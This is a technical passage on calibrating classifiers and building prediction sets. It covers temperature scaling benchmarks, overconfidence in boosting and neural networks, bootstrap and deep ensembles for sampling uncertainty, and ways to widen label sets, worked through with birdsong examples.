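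How much temperature scaling changes the probabilities indicates how wrong they were. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature scaling and dozens of other corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one trained classifier with one data set. One of its measures is the calibration error, which groups test inputs into 15 bins by confidence and takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin. The table gives the average reduction in this error from temperature scaling.

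| Experiments | Number | Reduction in calibration error (points, with 95% margin) |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, several labels | 20 | 8.6 ± 2.9 |
| Image classifiers, ImageNet | 8 | 3.2 ± 1.6 |
| Image classifiers, two labels | 13 | 2.2 ± 1.8 |
| Classical tabular models, several labels | 520 | 1.1 ± 0.8 |
| Classical tabular models, two labels | 832 | 0.7 ± 0.6 |
| Newer neural tabular models, two labels | 314 | 0.6 ± 0.6 |
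| Newer neural tabular models, several labels | 84 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

The image classifiers range from older convolutional networks to vision transformers. Without the correction, the networks would have been noticeably less well calibrated even on ImageNet, so their plug-in sets might well have had larger gaps than those in the coverage table.

The binned calibration error is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. With 1,000 test inputs spread evenly over 15 bins and an accuracy of 80% in each, chance alone produces an error of about 4 points. The amount by which a correction reduces the error is more informative than the error itself, because part of this noise cancels in the difference. The error also has no sign, but a plot of accuracy against confidence in each bin shows whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.

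### Boosted trees and other tabular classifiers

With two labels, calibration error limits the coverage gap. When the classifier's estimate q for the top label is at most 0.9, randomised 90% sets lose 0.1/(1 − q) points of coverage per point of overconfidence. When q is above 0.9, they lose 0.9/q points. Neither rate exceeds 1, so a two-label classifier with a true calibration error of 1 point loses at most 1 point of coverage.

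The classical models in CalArena are three libraries for gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), two kinds of decision-tree forest, logistic regression and two neural networks. On their two-label tasks, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error by 0.7 points on average. The largest average reduction, 2.4 points, came from a method that sorts predictions into bins, which has an advantage because the error is also measured with bins. Berta and colleagues conclude that no correction consistently improved on the original probabilities in this group. Typical gaps for such classifiers are therefore probably a point or two at most, although the averages cover all eight models and individual data sets may differ a lot.

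In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested 21 classifiers on two-label tabular tasks. Platt scaling, which multiplies the score by one fitted number and adds another, lowered log loss in only 49.8% of cases. Venn–Abers, the best correction on average, lowered it by 14%, but the benefit varied greatly between models. Corrections generally helped linear discriminant analysis, a simple linear method, and generally made CatBoost worse. This would be expected if CatBoost's probabilities were already good, but holding out data for the correction also left less for training, and Manokhin and Grønhaug say they cannot separate the two effects.

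Neither benchmark measured the coverage of prediction sets, and with more than two labels, errors below the top label matter as well.

### Language models

A language model can serve as a classifier if the user reads off the probabilities it gives to the label words. In their study of early stopping, Berta and colleagues cite several findings that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often well calibrated. Such a model predicts each example before training on it, so it has little chance to become confident by memorising. Fine-tuning for a specific task usually takes many passes over a small data set, and can undo this calibration.

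This would make a fine-tuned language model more likely than the model it started from to produce prediction sets that cover too little. CalArena does not include language models and describes their calibration as an open challenge. Next-word prediction has so many possible labels that only a few correction methods are practical.

### Small gaps and overcoverage

The gap seems to have been small on three tasks studied in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), including the detection of radio interference. In these tasks, practical constraints fix the size of the prediction set, and the user wants to know how often the set will miss the true label. Estimates of this rate from conformal methods, which use held-out labelled data, were about as accurate as estimates taken directly from the model's probabilities, although both could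 have been wrong by similar amounts.

Plug-in sets can also cover far too much. In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) trained XGBoost on 51,278 people on probation to predict whether each would be arrested for a violent crime, arrested for a nonviolent crime or not arrested. They used another 51,277 people to find the cut-offs that give the desired coverage. Adding outcomes until their estimated probabilities totalled 74% was enough for 95% coverage, and a total of 40% was enough for 70% coverage. A whole-label plug-in set with a nominal coverage of 74% would thus have covered about 95%.

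Rounding explains much of this surplus. Kuchibhotla and Berk list estimated probabilities for four people, and those in each person's 74% set add up to about 100%, 80%, 84% and 100%, or 91% on average. The rest may come from how they trained the classifier. They gave extra weight to more serious mistakes, such as failing to foresee a violent arrest. The classifier then predicted a violent arrest for 17% of people, although only 9% had one. This weighting distorts the probabilities by design, so plug-in sets from a classifier trained this way need not reach their nominal coverage.

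### Comparisons that separate the causes

A gap can have several causes at once, and they call for different remedies. Each cause has a comparison that tends to reveal it.

| Cause | Usual effect on coverage | Comparison | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling uncertainty | Too low | Train on a quarter, half and all of the data | The gap shrinks as the data grow |
| Overfitted confidence | Too low | Follow training and test log loss during training | Training loss keeps falling while test loss rises |
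| Model too simple | Too low for some inputs, too high for others | Train a more flexible model | Both losses are high and close together, and the flexible model lowers both |
| Wrong training labels | Too high if the errors are random, too low if the model memorises them | Have experts relabel some test examples | Coverage changes with the corrected labels |
| Changed population | Usually too low | Test on old and on recent data | The gap appears only in the recent data |

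It makes sense to start with the last comparison, because it needs no retraining, and then look at the loss curves, which most training software records anyway.

### Sampling uncertainty and the learning curve

When sampling uncertainty is the only cause, theory for simple models predicts a gap roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of training examples, so doubling the data should halve the gap. Suppose the gap is 6 points with 5,000 training examples, 4 with 10,000 and 3 with 20,000. The first doubling removes 2 points and the second removes 1, so further doublings should remove 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the gap should approach 2 points. With 20,000 examples, about 1 point of the gap comes from sampling uncertainty, and the other 2 come from something that more data of the same kind will not remove.

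A measurement this precise needs test sets of at least 10,000 examples and an average over several training samples at each training-set size. The settings also need retuning at each size, because the best penalty or number of rounds depends on the amount of data. For boosted trees and large networks, the extrapolation is only a rough guide.

### Confidence that keeps growing during training

Many classifiers keep becoming more confident during training long after their accuracy has stopped improving. Suppose a classifier with two labels is right 85% of the time. If it gives its top label a probability of 0.85 on every input, its log loss on new data is 0.42. If it gives 0.99 instead, it makes the same mistakes, but its log loss is 0.70. The randomised 90% sets then cover only 0.9 × 85% / 0.99, or about 77%.

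Berta and colleagues similarly split log loss into two parts. Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible correction of the probabilities (0.42 in the example). Calibration error, here in units of log loss, is the part that the correction removes (0.28). The two parts can reach their lowest values at different points in training. In an image classifier they trained, refinement error was still falling after the total validation loss had begun to rise. Stopping at the lowest validation loss is therefore a compromise that leaves some overconfidence in place. They suggest stopping where the validation loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then applying the scaling. The reduction in loss from scaling, calculated after every pass through the training data, also shows when overconfidence sets in.

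A training loss close to zero is a warning sign for neural networks. If the true probability of the likelier label is 0.85 for every input, no classifier can have an expected log loss below 0.42 on new data. In that case, a training loss near zero means the network has memorised the random part of the labels. Bai and colleagues cite a 2017 measurement by Guo and colleagues, who found that a network for CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. In a two-label problem, overconfidence of that size on every input would reduce the coverage of 90% sets to about 78%. Guo and colleagues also found that making networks deeper and wider made them more overconfident, even when it improved their accuracy.

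### Settings that matter in boosting

Boosted trees become more confident with every round, and the settings control how fast. Suppose the same five training recordings, all of wrens, share a leaf in every round. In the common version of boosting for two labels, each round raises the wren score by the learning rate divided by the current probability of wren. With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of wren rises from 0.50 to 0.82 after 10 rounds, 0.93 after 20 and 0.997 after 50.

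If the true probability of wren in this leaf is 0.80, five recordings will all be wrens about a third of the time. Many small leaves therefore contain only one species by chance, and boosting pushes their estimates towards 1. With 50 recordings in the leaf, the chance that all are wrens is about one in 70,000. A larger minimum leaf size reduces overconfidence, but it also blurs real differences between small groups.

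Some libraries limit the climb. By default, XGBoost rejects a leaf if the sum of p(1 − p) over its examples is less than 1, where p is each example's current probability. For five examples with the same p, this happens once p passes about 0.72. XGBoost also shrinks each leaf's value with a penalty, so the climb is slower than in the example.

The final probabilities depend mostly on the product of the number of rounds and the learning rate. In the example, halving the rate while doubling the rounds leaves them almost unchanged, so a low learning rate does not prevent overconfidence if training continues for longer. With too few rounds, the classifier is underconfident and the sets cover too much. After 10 rounds, the estimate is 0.82 even if every such recording is a wren.

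Early stopping ends training when the loss on validation data stops improving. Berta and colleagues tested XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular data sets, using five random splits per data set and 30 random combinations of settings per split. On most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, temperature scaling after early stopping lowered the test loss further. Results on smaller or easier data sets were noisier. Choosing the stopping point by accuracy instead often gave a high loss even after temperature scaling, so it is a bad choice when the probabilities matter.

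### Models that are too simple

A model that is too simple does not always produce a gap. Suppose half of all recordings have a true wren probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, but the model cannot tell the two halves apart and estimates 0.80 for all. Its probabilities are calibrated, and randomised 90% sets cover exactly 90% on average, but coverage is 97.5% for the first half and 82.5% for the second.

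A gap appears when the model's form prevents it from fitting the true probabilities. Logistic regression assumes that the probability approaches 1 as the score increases. If one recording in ten contains background birdsong that hides the wren, the true probability may never exceed 0.90, while the fitted curve continues to 0.99. The sets for those inputs cover about 82%. The same curve may be too low for other inputs. More training examples will not help, but a more flexible model will, and a new feature, such as a measure of background noise, may help too.

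### Wrong training labels

Random labelling errors make a well-fitted classifier underconfident about the correct labels. If the true probability of wren is 0.95 and 10% of training labels are flipped at random, wren's share of the training labels is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. A classifier that learns this share produces randomised 90% sets that contain the correct label 96.4% of the time. These sets are larger than they need to be, but a test on data with the same rate of errors won't reveal this, because the measured coverage is exactly 90%.

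A model flexible enough to memorise its training data also memorises the wrong labels and becomes confident of the wrong answer for similar inputs, which lowers coverage. Systematic labelling errors are worse. If the labellers always mistake young robins for wrens, the classifier will learn to do the same with high confidence, and its sets will almost never contain the right label for a young robin. Test data from the same labellers will not reveal this gap.

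An expert can check a few hundred test examples, and the user can then compare the coverage of the same sets under the old and corrected labels. The training examples with the highest loss after only a few rounds or passes, before the model memorises them, are also worth checking because they include many of the mislabelled ones, though others are just hard.

### A changed population

Coverage on held-out data is a poor guide to coverage on inputs from a different source. The nine ImageNet networks were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet-V2. If their confidence had stayed the same, they would have been overconfident by about that much. Their plug-in sets still covered 88.8% to 89.7%, because Angelopoulos and colleagues refitted the temperatures on the new images, but the sets were about two to three times as large. A user without labels from the new population could not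 refit the temperatures or measure the gap.

Sometimes some labels become more common while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Suppose a classifier learned from recordings that were half wrens and half robins, and it gives one recording a 0.70 chance of being a wren, which is correct for that mix. In a forest with one wren for every nine robins, the odds of 7 to 3 shrink by a factor of nine, and the true probability is about 0.21. If the user knows the new frequencies, the same arithmetic corrects every estimate without new labels or retraining.

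### What one correction for all inputs leaves behind

Temperature scaling can remove the average gap but still leave large errors for individual inputs. Suppose a two-label classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.95 on every recording, but that label is right for 90% of clear recordings and 70% of noisy ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Accuracy is 80% overall, so the best temperature is about 2.1, which turns 0.95 into 0.80.

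| Randomised 90% sets | Clear recordings | Noisy recordings | All recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before temperature scaling | 85.3% | 66.3% | 75.8% |
| After temperature scaling | 95.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

The average gap of 14 points has disappeared, but coverage is still 5 points too low on noisy recordings and 5 points too high on clear ones. This happens because the method chooses the temperature that minimizes log loss. At that temperature, the average score of the true labels equals the average score expected under the corrected probabilities. This equality needs to hold only on average over all held-out inputs, so too much confidence on some can offset too little on others.

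In Berta and colleagues' model with two equally common labels and normally distributed features, a single temperature makes the classifier perfectly calibrated despite the offsetting. If one label is more common, the correction also needs a constant added to the score. A correction that uses only the classifier's probabilities can't separate inputs that get the same estimate, like the clear and noisy recordings. Separating them takes new features or a better model.

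More flexible corrections can repair other errors, such as probabilities that are too high for one particular label, but they have more parameters to estimate from the held-out data, which adds sampling uncertainty. Matrix scaling, for example, multiplies the scores for all labels by a fitted matrix. In CalArena's image experiments with several labels, matrix scaling without a penalty raised the calibration error by 4.2 points and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. With carefully chosen penalties, it lowered the calibration error by 8.9 points, slightly more than the 8.6 points from a single temperature. For the thousand categories of ImageNet, the matrix would have about a million entries, and Berta and colleagues left it out because it was too slow to fit.

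## Estimating sampling uncertainty with bootstrap ensembles

Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities of one trained classifier but doesn't measure how much they would vary with different training data. Collecting many new samples and retraining on each would measure this, but few people can do so. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, imitates this process by drawing new training sets from the original one. The classifiers trained on these resamples form a bootstrap ensemble, and their disagreement about an input is an estimate of sampling uncertainty.

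### The algorithm

For a training set of n rows, the steps are:

1. Draw n rows at random with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the whole training recipe on the drawn rows with a new random seed. This includes choosing the settings, deciding when to stop and correcting the probabilities.
3. Record the new classifier's probabilities for every input of interest.
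4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 perhaps 50 to 200 times.
5. For each input and each label, calculate the average and the standard deviation of the recorded probabilities.

Trying 20 settings on each of 100 resamples in step 2 takes 2,000 training runs. Tuning once on the original data and reusing the settings takes less compute, but the ensemble's spread then leaves out the variation that tuning adds. Compromises between the two are common. *PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares several algorithms once on a single split of the data, drops the poor ones, and retrains the rest on every resample. The spread then includes disagreement between the remaining algorithms, but not the variation from selecting different algorithms on another sample.

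### A worked example

Take the noisy recording again, with true probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and suppose that five resamples give these estimates:

| Resample | Wren | Robin | Thrush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

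The probability of wren is therefore about 0.72, give or take 0.11. Five resamples are too few in practice, because a standard deviation calculated from five values is typically off by about a third. With 50 resamples, it is typically off by about a tenth.

Neural network researchers often summarize the spread for each input as one number, the mutual information. Entropy measures how unpredictable the label is, and equals minus the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. In the table, the entropy of the averaged probabilities is 0.724 and the average entropy of the five rows is 0.697. The mutual information is the difference, 0.027. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

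Jain and Bates (2025) proved in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that, with enough data, this number is about half the sum, over the labels, of each probability's variance divided by the probability itself. This formula also gives 0.027 in the example. Robin contributes about twice as much as wren, although its probability varies less, because the same variance adds more to the sum when a label is less likely. They also proved that the bootstrap's mutual information approaches that of a full Bayesian analysis, which starts from a prior distribution over the model's parameters and updates it with the data. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true probabilities and that the data determine its parameters uniquely. Neural networks usually violate the second assumption.

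### What the spread measures and what it misses

The bootstrap assumes that resamples differ from the original sample roughly as the original sample differs from the population. If the bent coin lands heads in eight of ten tosses, the share of heads has a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points across resamples, which matches the typical error of the original estimate.

The spread of the ensemble members measures how much the training procedure varies around its own average. If that average is wrong, the members can all give nearly the same wrong answer. For example, the earlier model cannot distinguish recordings with a true wren probability of 0.95 from those with 0.65. With 10,000 training recordings, the resampled estimates will all be close to 0.80, with a standard deviation of about 0.004, but every one will be off by about 0.15. A biased sample causes the same problem. If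 all the training recordings come from one forest, so do all the resamples, and the spread contains no information about other forests.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the systematic error often comes from training, even when the model is flexible enough. Regularisation, for example, pulls every member towards smoother predictions. They illustrate this with simulated data in which a curve oscillates rapidly on the left, with hardly any noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The neural networks in their ensemble differed only in random seed. On the left, they missed the true curve in much the same way, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. The networks were also trained to predict the noise level, and their noise estimates included their own error.

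Because the data were simulated, the true variation in the predictions could also be measured. Ten networks were trained on each of 20 training sets, and the variation in their predictions was compared with the estimates from several methods. All the estimates were too low, including those from bootstrap ensembles, so the paper recommends treating such estimates as lower bounds. The networks predicted numbers rather than labels, so the size of the shortfall may differ for classifiers, but the reasoning about shared error applies to both.

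### Weaker members

The probability that a given row is missed in all n draws is (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 37% for all but the smallest data sets. A resample therefore contains about 63% of the distinct rows, and the rest of its n rows are duplicates.

For a simple statistic such as an average, the spread across bootstrap resamples has the right size even though each resample repeats some rows and omits others. But a flexible model learns less from copies than from new rows, so the ensemble's members are less accurate than the original classifier. They may also vary more than classifiers trained on n distinct rows would, which can make the spread too wide.

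One remedy is to keep every row and give each a random weight, averaging 1, instead of a whole number of copies. Jain and Bates used such weights in their main experiments, but the networks were still less accurate than those trained on unweighted data. Average accuracy fell from 83% to 80% on CIFAR-10, and from 55% to 51% on ImageNet with images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The random weights vary as much as the numbers of copies do, so some rows still have little effect on training.

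### Copies in the validation data

Many recipes hold out part of the training data to decide when to stop training. If the bootstrap resample is drawn first and then split at random, copies of the same row can land on both sides. With a tenth of the resample held out for validation, about 59% of the validation rows also have a copy in the training part (1 − e^−0.9). Memorising the training rows then lowers the validation loss, so training runs too long and the ensemble members become overconfident.

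The split should therefore keep all copies of a row on the same side. One simple way is to divide the original rows into training and validation parts, then resample within each part. Another is to use the rows left out of the resample (the out-of-bag rows) to decide when to stop training, but they are then no longer fresh data for setting a prediction set's cut-off. Cross-validation for choosing settings has the same problem, since with five folds about 55% of the rows in each test fold have a copy in the training folds.

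### Rows that belong together

Resampling single rows assumes that they are independent. If the data contain ten recordings of each bird, a resample of rows leaves out any given bird only about once in 20,000 times, so nearly every ensemble member trains on recordings of every bird. The spread of the members' predictions then captures little of the variation that a different set of birds would cause. It is better to draw birds with replacement and include all the recordings of each drawn bird, which leaves out about 37% of the birds each time.

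In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated how clustering by person affects confidence intervals for a classifier's test scores, using texts by many people. The classifier was right about 90% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied from person to person. Such clustering multiplies the variance of the score by about 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of texts per person and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between people. With ρ = 0.1 and 30 texts per person, the variance is 3.9 times as large, so the standard error nearly doubles.

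With about three texts per person, nominal 95% intervals from resampling individual texts covered the true score about 92% of the time, even after a small-sample correction. Resampling whole people, with the same correction, raised coverage to about 95%. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, resampling people and keeping all their texts gave 91.7% coverage. Also resampling the texts within each person raised coverage to 94.7%, but this method gave intervals that were too wide when each person had only a few texts.

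### Resampling the data or changing the seed

A neural network's predictions also depend on its random starting weights and on the order in which it sees the training examples. A deep ensemble uses only this variation, because all its members train on the same complete data with different random seeds.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) noted that resampling can hurt networks because each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training rows. It proposed relying on random starting weights and shuffling instead, and found that these were enough for good performance. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks with different starting weights differ more than networks sampled near one trained solution. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) reported no improvement from adding resampling to a deep ensemble.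 Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested whether the missing rows explained this. Even after they allowed for the share of distinct rows, bootstrapped networks were no better than simpler alternatives. Those experiments used small ensembles on problems with little label noise, so they leave open how resampling does on noisy data.

Later comparisons found smaller differences. *Posterior Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks using Data Augmentation* (2024) compared ensembles of four networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and FMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Deep ensembles reached 99.3% accuracy on MNIST and 91.5% on FMNIST, while ensembles with randomly weighted rows reached 99.2% and 91.2%.

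Jain and Bates measured how much each source contributes to the disagreement. For most data sets, they trained 25 networks with different seeds on each of 25 reweighted versions of the data, then split the mutual information into a part due to the seeds and a part due to the data. The table shows the size of the data part relative to the seed part.

| Data set | Training examples | Data part relative to seed part, random weights | Same, ordinary resampling |
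|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1.28 million | 0.30 | not tested |
| AG News (news articles) | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 900 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The seeds contributed more than the data on every data set, and a deep ensemble trained on the original data captured 84% to 98% of the seed part. This helps explain why resampling added little in the earlier experiments. The data part was largest for ISIC, which has only 900 training images, but other factors matter too. When Jain and Bates cut the CIFAR-10 training data to a twentieth, the ratio rose only from 0.11 to 0.21.

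Jain and Bates conclude that a larger deep ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. This is true of the uncertainty that comes from the random seed, because averaging removes it. For example, suppose a predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.08 from the seed and 0.06 from the choice of training data. The total for a single network is then √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10. For the average of 25 networks trained on the same data, it is about 0.06, nearly all from the choice of data. Someone who uses the average therefore needs an estimate of the data part, which a deep ensemble cannot provide. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) estimates it in regression with less computation, by training an ordinary deep ensemble and then repeating a small part of each member's training on new data.

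Logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights has one best solution, so if training runs to the end, the random seed makes no difference and a seed ensemble has no spread. Boosted trees without random subsampling also usually give the same model every time, so resampling the data is essential for both kinds of model.

### Cheap substitutes from one trained network

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. If it is left on at prediction time, repeated predictions for the same input differ, and their spread can be used in place of an ensemble's. Agarwal and colleagues do this for large networks, or add random noise to the trained weights. Neither approach requires retraining, but the size of the spread depends on the dropout rate or noise level, which the user chooses. In their method, a later calibration step corrects the scale, so the spread mainly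 needs to be larger for inputs whose predictions are more uncertain.

Another shortcut uses influence functions, which estimate how the parameters would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Adding up the estimated changes for a random set of example weights gives an approximate bootstrap member without training another network. Jain and Bates tried this with a small network on handwritten digits, adjusting only the last two layers. The resulting uncertainties were about a tenth as large as those from dropout. They suspect that the method misses the uncertainty due to the random seed, since all the approximate members come from a single trained network.

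### Ensembles of boosted trees

The trees in a boosted model cannot serve as ensemble members because each tree corrects the ones before it. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, therefore trained ten separate models of 1,000 trees each. Each tree used a random subset of the data, and the models differed only in their random seeds. Unlike in a bootstrap ensemble, each model is trained on practically all the rows over its 1,000 rounds, so the spread among the models probably captures less of the sampling uncertainty.

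On eight classification tasks, the ensembles were hardly better than single models at identifying which predictions were likely to be wrong. Disagreement between the members was small compared with label randomness, so it changed the total uncertainty little. Disagreement was much more useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, which Malinin and colleagues took from an unrelated data set. The chance that an unfamiliar input received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one was 87% to 99% across the tasks when measured by disagreement, and 29% to 86% when measured by a single model's total uncertainty. Guessing would give 50%.

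They also built "virtual" ensembles from one training run by saving the model every 50 rounds in the second half of training. These take no more compute than a single model. But successive versions share most of their trees, so their predictions differed far less than those of separately trained models. The virtual ensembles were worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs on seven of the eight tasks, with scores of 67% to 93%. This is a serious weakness for prediction sets, which depend on the size of the spread as well as its ranking.

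### Statistical theory for boosting

A theoretical formula can sometimes replace resampling. *Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (Fang, Tan and Hooker, 2025) derives confidence intervals for a modified form of boosting that predicts numbers. It averages the trees instead of adding them up, so that the predictions converge as the number of rounds grows. An earlier version by Zhou and Hooker recovered at most half of the true signal and needed rescaling. The new versions recover more, either by ignoring a random subset of earlier trees when fitting each new one or by growing several trees in parallel.

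In the limit, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. If the noise in each outcome has standard deviation σ, the prediction has standard deviation σ times r, where r is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An average of 11 equally weighted outcomes, for example, has an r of about 0.3. With σ = 2 and r = 0.3, the intervals at 95% are:

| Interval | What it should contain | Half-width |
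|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, 1.96σr | The true average outcome for this input | 1.18 |
| Reproduction interval, √2 times as wide | The prediction of a model trained on another sample | 1.66 |
| Prediction interval, 1.96σ√(1 + r²) | A new outcome | 4.09 |

The proof needs strong assumptions. For example, the outcomes used to set the values in a tree's leaves must not influence how the tree splits the data. Convergence is also slow. In theory, r shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2(d + 1))), where d is the number of features. With five features, halving r takes about 4,000 times as much data.

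In simulations with a standard test function, Fang and colleagues trained 30 models and checked the intervals on new data. Prediction intervals did well after an adjustment on held-out data. The reproduction intervals missed their nominal coverage, as did the confidence intervals when judged separately at each input. These results do not cover classifiers, which Fang and colleagues leave to future work because the different loss function would need a new theorem. Standard boosting libraries also use a different algorithm, so the formulas do not apply to an ordinary XGBoost model even in regression.

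### When the bootstrap itself covers too little

With few examples, the bootstrap can miss sampling uncertainty completely. If the bent coin lands heads in all ten tosses, which happens 11% of the time, every resample is also all heads. The spread across resamples is then zero, and the interval for the probability of heads contains only the value 1. A nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true value of 0.80 at most 89% of the time.

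A similar problem arises wherever the training data contain only one label among similar inputs. If the only five recordings of a certain kind are all wrens, no resample can contain a robin of that kind. Ensemble members may still disagree because they group the recordings differently, but the data contain no direct evidence of the missing label.

Anglin's simulations show the same weakness in intervals for F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the classifier flags). One text in ten belonged to the category of interest. With 30 to 100 test texts, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals rarely reached 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 they often still fell short of 95%. With 30 texts, only about three are true cases, so many resamples contain almost none. Adding one artificial example of each possible outcome (a correct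 or incorrect flag, and a correct or incorrect non-flag) before resampling brought coverage to about 95% in almost all settings. These intervals describe a classifier's test score, not its probability for a single input, and one artificial example per label should not be expected to repair a whole classifier in the same way.

When a model has many parameters, leaving rows out of a resample can change the fit qualitatively. In one setting, Clarté and colleagues found that the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression grow without limit below about 2.4 examples per feature. In that setting, a data set with 3.5 examples per feature is above the threshold, but its resamples contain only about 2.2 distinct examples per feature, and copies do not make the labels harder to separate. The weights of nearly every ensemble member would therefore grow without limit although the original classifier's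 would not, and the spread among members would no longer describe the original classifier.

For large networks, too little spread is the more likely problem. Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fellaji and Pennerath, who found that the epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks can collapse as the networks grow, although one would expect it to rise because each parameter has less data. That result concerns Bayesian methods, so direct measurements of how bootstrap coverage changes with classifier size would be more informative.

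## Widening the set to allow for sampling uncertainty

The spread of a bootstrap ensemble estimates how much each label's probability would change if the classifier were trained on different data. The prediction set has to be wider to restore coverage. For most classifiers, the exact amount of widening can't be calculated, but it can for the simpler problem of predicting the next value from a normal distribution.

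### Predicting one more value

Suppose someone has ten values from a normal distribution and wants an interval that contains an eleventh value 95% of the time. If they knew the distribution, they would take its mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The plug-in interval uses the sample mean and standard deviation instead, and contains the next value only about 90.6% of the time.

The correct interval is wider than the plug-in interval for two reasons. First, the sample mean varies, with a tenth of the variance of a single value, so the difference between the new value and the sample mean has 1.1 times the variance of a single value. This adds 4.9% to the width, since the square root of 1.1 is 1.049. Second, the sample standard deviation varies, and underestimating it loses more coverage than overestimating it by the same amount gains. Allowing for this means replacing the normal distribution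 with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.26, which widens the interval by another 15%. The correct interval is the sample mean plus or minus 2.37 sample standard deviations, 21% wider than the plug-in interval. Tian and colleagues trace this interval to a 1935 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher.

With 100 values, the plug-in interval covers 94.6%, and the correct interval is only 1.7% wider. Sampling uncertainty adds so little because the variances of independent errors add, rather than their standard deviations. With ten values, the sample mean is typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, but this error alone widens the interval by only 5%.

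The interval is exact because the distance from the new value to the sample mean, divided by the sample standard deviation, has the same distribution whatever the true mean and standard deviation are. Classifiers generally have no such quantity, so people use approximations. Four common methods turn an ensemble or a fitted model into a wider label set.

### Averaging the members' probabilities

The simplest method averages the probabilities from an ensemble's members and builds one set from the average. Suppose an ensemble has two members, which give a recording probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.15, 0.35) for wren, robin and thrush. The user wants randomised sets with a nominal coverage of 90%.

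A set built from the first member alone always includes wren and includes robin 80% of the time, for an average of 1.8 labels. If the second member is correct, this set covers only 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 62%. Averaging the two members' probabilities gives 0.60 for wren and 0.20 each for robin and thrush. A set built from these averages always includes wren and robin and includes thrush half the time, for an average of 2.5 labels. It covers 97.5% if the first member is correct and 82.5% if the second is, which averages to the 90% target if the two members are equally likely to be correct.

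Averaging does not always widen the set. If the bent coin lands heads in eight of ten tosses, the share of heads varies across resamples, but its average is still 0.80, so the set is the same as the one from the original estimate. Averaging widens the set when the members are more extreme than their average. For example, a decision tree grown until each leaf holds one training recording gives a single species a probability of 1, while the average of 100 such trees divides the probability among all the species the trees picked.

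### An upper bound for each label

Another method sets an upper bound on each label's probability, equal to the highest value any member gives it, and limits the total of these bounds over the labels left out. In the example, the upper bounds are 0.70 for wren, 0.25 for robin and 0.35 for thrush. Leaving out robin 40% of the time uses the whole 10% allowance, since 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The set then has 2.6 labels on average and contains the true label 90% or 94% of the time, depending on which member is right.

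With many labels, the upper bounds add up quickly. Suppose the target coverage is 90%, and 990 unlikely labels each have an estimated probability of 0.0001 and an upper bound of 0.0005. The estimates total 9.9%, so a plug-in set could omit all 990 labels. The upper bounds total 49.5%, so the cautious set can omit only 200. The highest estimate in an ensemble also tends to grow with the number of members, which is a reason to use a fixed percentile instead.

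A credal set is a closed, convex set of plausible probability distributions, where convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set also belongs to it. The smallest credal set for an ensemble consists of the members and all their mixtures. Upper and lower bounds on each label's probability give a larger one. In the example, the larger set includes (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), although no mixture of the two members gives these probabilities. This is why the prediction set needs 2.6 labels, slightly more than necessary to protect against the two members.

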